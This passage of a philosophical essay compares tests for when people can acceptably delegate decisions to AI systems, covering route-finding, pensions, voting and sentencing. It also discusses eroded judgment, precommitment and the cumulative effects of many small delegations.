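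Different people can meet different conditions, so a tenant need not understand an allocation program if she can reach a caseworker who understands it and has the power to correct it. The conditions become stricter as the stakes rise, and formal rights don't always satisfy them. For example, Yao does not count an opt-out as a real refusal if it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. But the conditions have no thresholds, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether an agency meets them.

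Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, proposed a framework in 2018 for people who use AI in their private lives. It starts from what makes a task worth doing. Dividing a restaurant bill is worth doing only for the right answer, so a diner loses nothing by letting a phone do it. Reading philosophy is also worth doing for its own sake, at least for Danaher. He offers three principles about risks and rewards:

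- **Losing the ability:** Delegation may be fine if the task matters mainly for its results and the user is unlikely to lose access to the assistant. Otherwise she should probably keep up her own skill.
- **Losing autonomy:** Filtering helps when there are too many options to consider. A user should probably avoid an assistant when the options are few and she finds its maker's motives or power abhorrent.
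- **Personal relationships:** A user should not delegate an act whose main value lies in her conscious attention, such as some messages to a partner.

When Danaher's bank began to track his spending automatically, he saved more money, though he presumably got worse at tracking it himself. He considers this a clear gain. He also cites research suggesting that people who are short of money or time have less attention for everything else, so delegating some tasks could improve their judgment on others. He points out that the principle about relationships is less clear than it looks, because people often say "I love you" to a partner automatically, and anyone who objects to a machine sending the words has to explain why that is worse.

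### What people can undo

Reversibility can serve as a separate test, since it depends less on anyone's state of mind. Anthropic lists it among the factors that determine how serious a harm is. One version of the test requires that someone can notice and correct a mistake before serious harm becomes permanent. A driver on the wrong road notices within minutes and turns round. The saver can switch funds in a week, but she may not notice for ten years that she should.

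Reliance on a system may be hard to undo even when its individual results are easy to undo. A court could let an appeal judge correct any sentence that a program recommends, but it would still fail the test if, after fifteen years, none of its judges had ever sentenced anyone without the program.

The test also permits some delegations that seem wrong. A man could have an assistant write all his messages to his children, and he could correct any mistake the next day. For years, hardly anything would be irreversible, yet most people would think he should have written the messages himself.

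### The four cases compared

The table applies each test to the four cases. It also includes Raz's conditions, under which people should follow a source if doing so helps them act on their own reasons better than their own judgment would, unless deciding for themselves matters more.

| Test | Following a route | Choosing a pension fund | Deciding how to vote | Sentencing an offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
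| Raz's conditions | Passes | Passes on returns, but perhaps not on arms shares | Fails if deciding for himself matters more | Unclear, because people disagree about which sentences are better |
| Approval on reflection | Passes for most drivers | Passes if she would accept how the adviser ranks funds | Varies from voter to voter | The judge's approval is not enough, because the offender serves the sentence |
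| Robustness to questions | Passes | Fails if a question about risk or arms would change her choice | Fails if a question about the candidates would change his vote | Fails if a question from the defence would change the sentence |
| Judgment and epistemic control | Fails in a strange city, if read strictly | Fails if she can't justify the choice | Fails if he can't give reasons of his own | Fails, because the judge knows only the summary |
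| Capacity conditions | Passes | Passes if others can check the adviser and correct its mistakes | Fails on taking part | Fails without usable reasons and a real appeal |
| Risks and rewards for the user | Passes | Passes if the provider's motives are acceptable | Doubtful if there are only two candidates | Does not apply |
| Reversibility | Passes | She can switch funds but not recover lost years | He must wait for the next election | Fails for time already served |

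Using an app to find a route passes every test except a strict reading of Mühlhoff's requirement. A driver in an unfamiliar city can't check the map or justify the route, except by pointing out that the app is usually right. But a requirement that ruled this out would also rule out taking a taxi. Mühlhoff wrote the requirement for language models, and it makes most sense for decisions that someone has to answer for. An ambulance driver is a different case under Danaher's principles. Someone could die if she lost the app for ten minutes, so she has good reason to learn the streets.

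On pensions, the main disagreement is whether the saver must be able to justify her choice herself. Mühlhoff would require this, while Yao would let regulators and independent advisers do much of the checking. Yao's approach seems better for comparing fees and returns, since few savers could check forty years of projections. It doesn't work for deciding whether to invest in arms companies, which the saver would still have to do herself.

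The tests give the most conflicting results for voting. Suppose the assistant recommends the candidate a citizen would have chosen after a month of careful thought, and he follows the recommendation. His vote is robust to questions, even though he never asked any. But it fails the capacity conditions, because he took no part in the argument that elections are supposed to provoke. The conflict is over whether a good vote is one for the right candidate or one the citizen has worked out himself. Someone who votes only to get certain policies will find the second answer fussy, while someone who agrees with Tocqueville that self-government needs practice will find the first dangerous.

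The number of options also matters. A choice between two candidates needs little filtering, but some American ballots list dozens of offices and measures, and few voters can research them all. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions, generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. An assistant that did this and also raised questions the voter had missed would satisfy nearly every test, provided the voter then made up his own mind.

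Many of the tests assume that people are making decisions about their own lives. In sentencing, the judge may wholeheartedly approve of relying on the program, but the offender goes to prison. Danaher leaves government uses out of his framework for similar reasons. Robustness to questions has a different problem because a judge who signs without thinking could pass if she happened to sign a sentence that she would have kept after hearing every question. She would fail Mühlhoff's requirement because she couldn't justify the sentence, and this seems the better result if an offender is entitled to reasons from an accountable official.

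The reversibility test does not favour human judges in the same way, because nobody can give back a year in prison, whether a judge or a program imposed it. If the program made fewer mistakes than judges do, it would also do less irreversible harm. The test therefore supports care and fast appeals, but it supports having a human decide only indirectly.

### Testing judgment that delegation may have weakened

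The hardest objection to these tests is that if long reliance on a machine has weakened a person's judgment or changed her standards, her approval of the machine is poor evidence that the reliance is acceptable. David Krakauer, whom Danaher quotes, compares people who let recommender systems choose for them to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus and no longer want to go home. If someone asked those sailors whether they approved of the lotus, they would sincerely say yes.

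The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this objection. Whatever distorted a person's desires may also have distorted her reflection on them, her reflection on that reflection, and so on without end. Philosophers usually reply by adding conditions on how she reflects or how she came to have her views, as Christman did. This helps, but someone still has to judge whether the history was acceptable. She would judge it by her present standards, and other people would have to guess what she would have thought before.

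Koralus recognizes the danger that AI aids involved in nearly all of people's decisions could change the criteria by which they judge choices, including the choice to keep using the aids, because people partly discover their values by making decisions. The objection applies more strongly to Danaher, who tells users worried about manipulation to trust their own judgment of whether a choice has made them happy, and thinks no third party can second-guess it. The sailors were happy, so this test would not have detected a problem. Reversibility doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to notice the mistake.

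One test is to take the machine away and see what people can do. Krakauer claims that skilled abacus users do as well without the abacus, because they have learned to picture it, but that using a calculator doesn't make people better at arithmetic without one. Yao recommends similar checks for students, such as defending an essay aloud or applying its argument to a new case. The saver could compare two unfamiliar funds without her adviser and explain which suits her.

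These checks need to be longer than people might expect. Suppose a professional used to get 85% of cases right and now gets 65%. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, she would pass about a quarter of the time, while a colleague still at 85% would fail about 7% of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 38, she would pass about 7% of the time and her colleague would fail about 3% of the time. The test also needs questions that have right answers, so it can detect a loss of skill much better than a change in values.

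Precommitment addresses values more directly. The saver could write down her priorities in advance, as a choice engine's user might, along with what would make her stop using the adviser. Patients do something similar when they write advance directives in case they later lose the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two standards for deciding on behalf of such a patient. Under "substituted judgment", the decision-maker tries to reconstruct the patient's own view of her interests, while "best interests" allows a more generic view. Someone applying substituted judgment for the saver could use her note as evidence.

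But the saver can still decide for herself, and it would be strange for a note from her thirties to be binding at fifty. The note would work better as a warning. If the adviser's recommendation conflicted with it, she could spend a month without the adviser and discuss the conflict with someone else before choosing, which would give her a chance to defend her new priorities without the adviser's help.

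The remaining reply is to have other people judge. Odysseus could see what the lotus had done because he hadn't eaten it. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that theories like Dworkin's and Christman's have trouble explaining how people claim, dispute and resolve questions about whether someone is autonomous, because they treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a practical one. If that is right, the sister's challenge to the saver's choice of fund is part of how people settle whether the choice is the saver's own, and not only evidence about a hidden fact.

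Outside reviewers bring their own standards, though, and they may use the same AI system. Reviewing voters would be dangerous. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and an official who could declare a citizen's judgment too eroded to count could also use that power to exclude people. Reviewers should therefore examine the assistant, not the voter. A court has a much stronger case for testing its judges, because they exercise power over others and can be replaced.

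The three replies seem sufficient for professional skills that people can test against known answers. They are weaker for a person's values, where the best protection is probably to begin the checks before she relies on the AI system.

### Counting many small delegations

Thomas Smith's worry that individually sound decisions can add up to dependence also applies to these tests. In Yao's examples, a teacher lets a model draft feedback because the class is too large, a manager accepts generated summaries because there are too many meetings, and a public office automates triage because its staff are overwhelmed. Each decision might pass every test in the table, but testing decisions one at a time won't reveal the dependence they create together.

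Anthropic partly addresses this problem by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, so that it chooses its answer as a policy. The company uses the exercise mainly to weigh the risk that some of them mean harm. It could also ask what would happen if one person sent 1,000 such messages over ten years. A user who had Claude write every apology, rather than a single harmless one, might become unable to apologise himself.

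A cumulative test would need a limit on total delegation as well as a standard for each case. Suppose each judge on a court sentences 100 offenders a year with the program's help. The court could require each judge to write down her own sentence in 20 of those cases before seeing the program's recommendation, and have an appeal judge assess her reasons. A judge who did this in only five cases would fail the test for the year, even if she had used the program properly every time. The figure of 20 is arbitrary, and researchers would have to find out how much practice judges need.

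An assistant's combined effect on all its users matters as well. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a race between two candidates and would otherwise split evenly. If 30,000 of them follow the same assistant, and it recommends one candidate to 55% of them instead of 50%, that candidate wins by 3,000 votes, although the assistant changed only 1,500. No voter could detect the tilt from their own recommendation. A test for political assistants would have to count how many voters follow each one and check its recommendations across many voters.

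Yao proposes a "distributional audit" to identify who becomes more capable through a system and who becomes less so. A lawyer who drafts faster with AI may keep enough expertise to catch its errors, while her client gets smoother service but understands less about his legal choices. Averaging the effects on both would hide the client's loss. The audit would also compare schools, because an educational platform might coach advantaged students through open-ended problems while steering others toward finishing narrow exercises.

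In private life, the signs would have to come from patterns of use. Sharma and colleagues classified conversations using criteria such as whether users repeatedly ask "What should I do?" and act on the answer uncritically, or can't proceed without AI on decisions they should make themselves. An assistant could count such episodes over months and show the user the result. But this would require a detailed record of the user's doubts and decisions, and Koralus argues that systems so close to a person's thinking need enough privacy to protect freedom of thought. The count should probably stay on the user's device, where neither the provider nor an employer could read it.

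More frequent checks don't always improve oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends adding some "cognitive friction" to keep human overseers from approving everything by habit, but warns that too many approval requests create the same habit. Yao would also distinguish friction that teaches people something, such as stating a goal before seeing a recommendation, from needless paperwork, which most burdens those with the least time. A thorough yearly review might therefore protect judgment better than a question before every decision.

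Any count of delegation also needs the right unit, which is the decision that no person considered. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that researchers should locate delegation instead of assuming it, and with AI agents it can be hard to find. A saver who asks her AI adviser forty questions about funds may be learning a great deal, while one who types "manage my pension" makes a single request that may lead to hundreds of decisions over thirty years. A test that counted requests would flag the first saver instead of the second.
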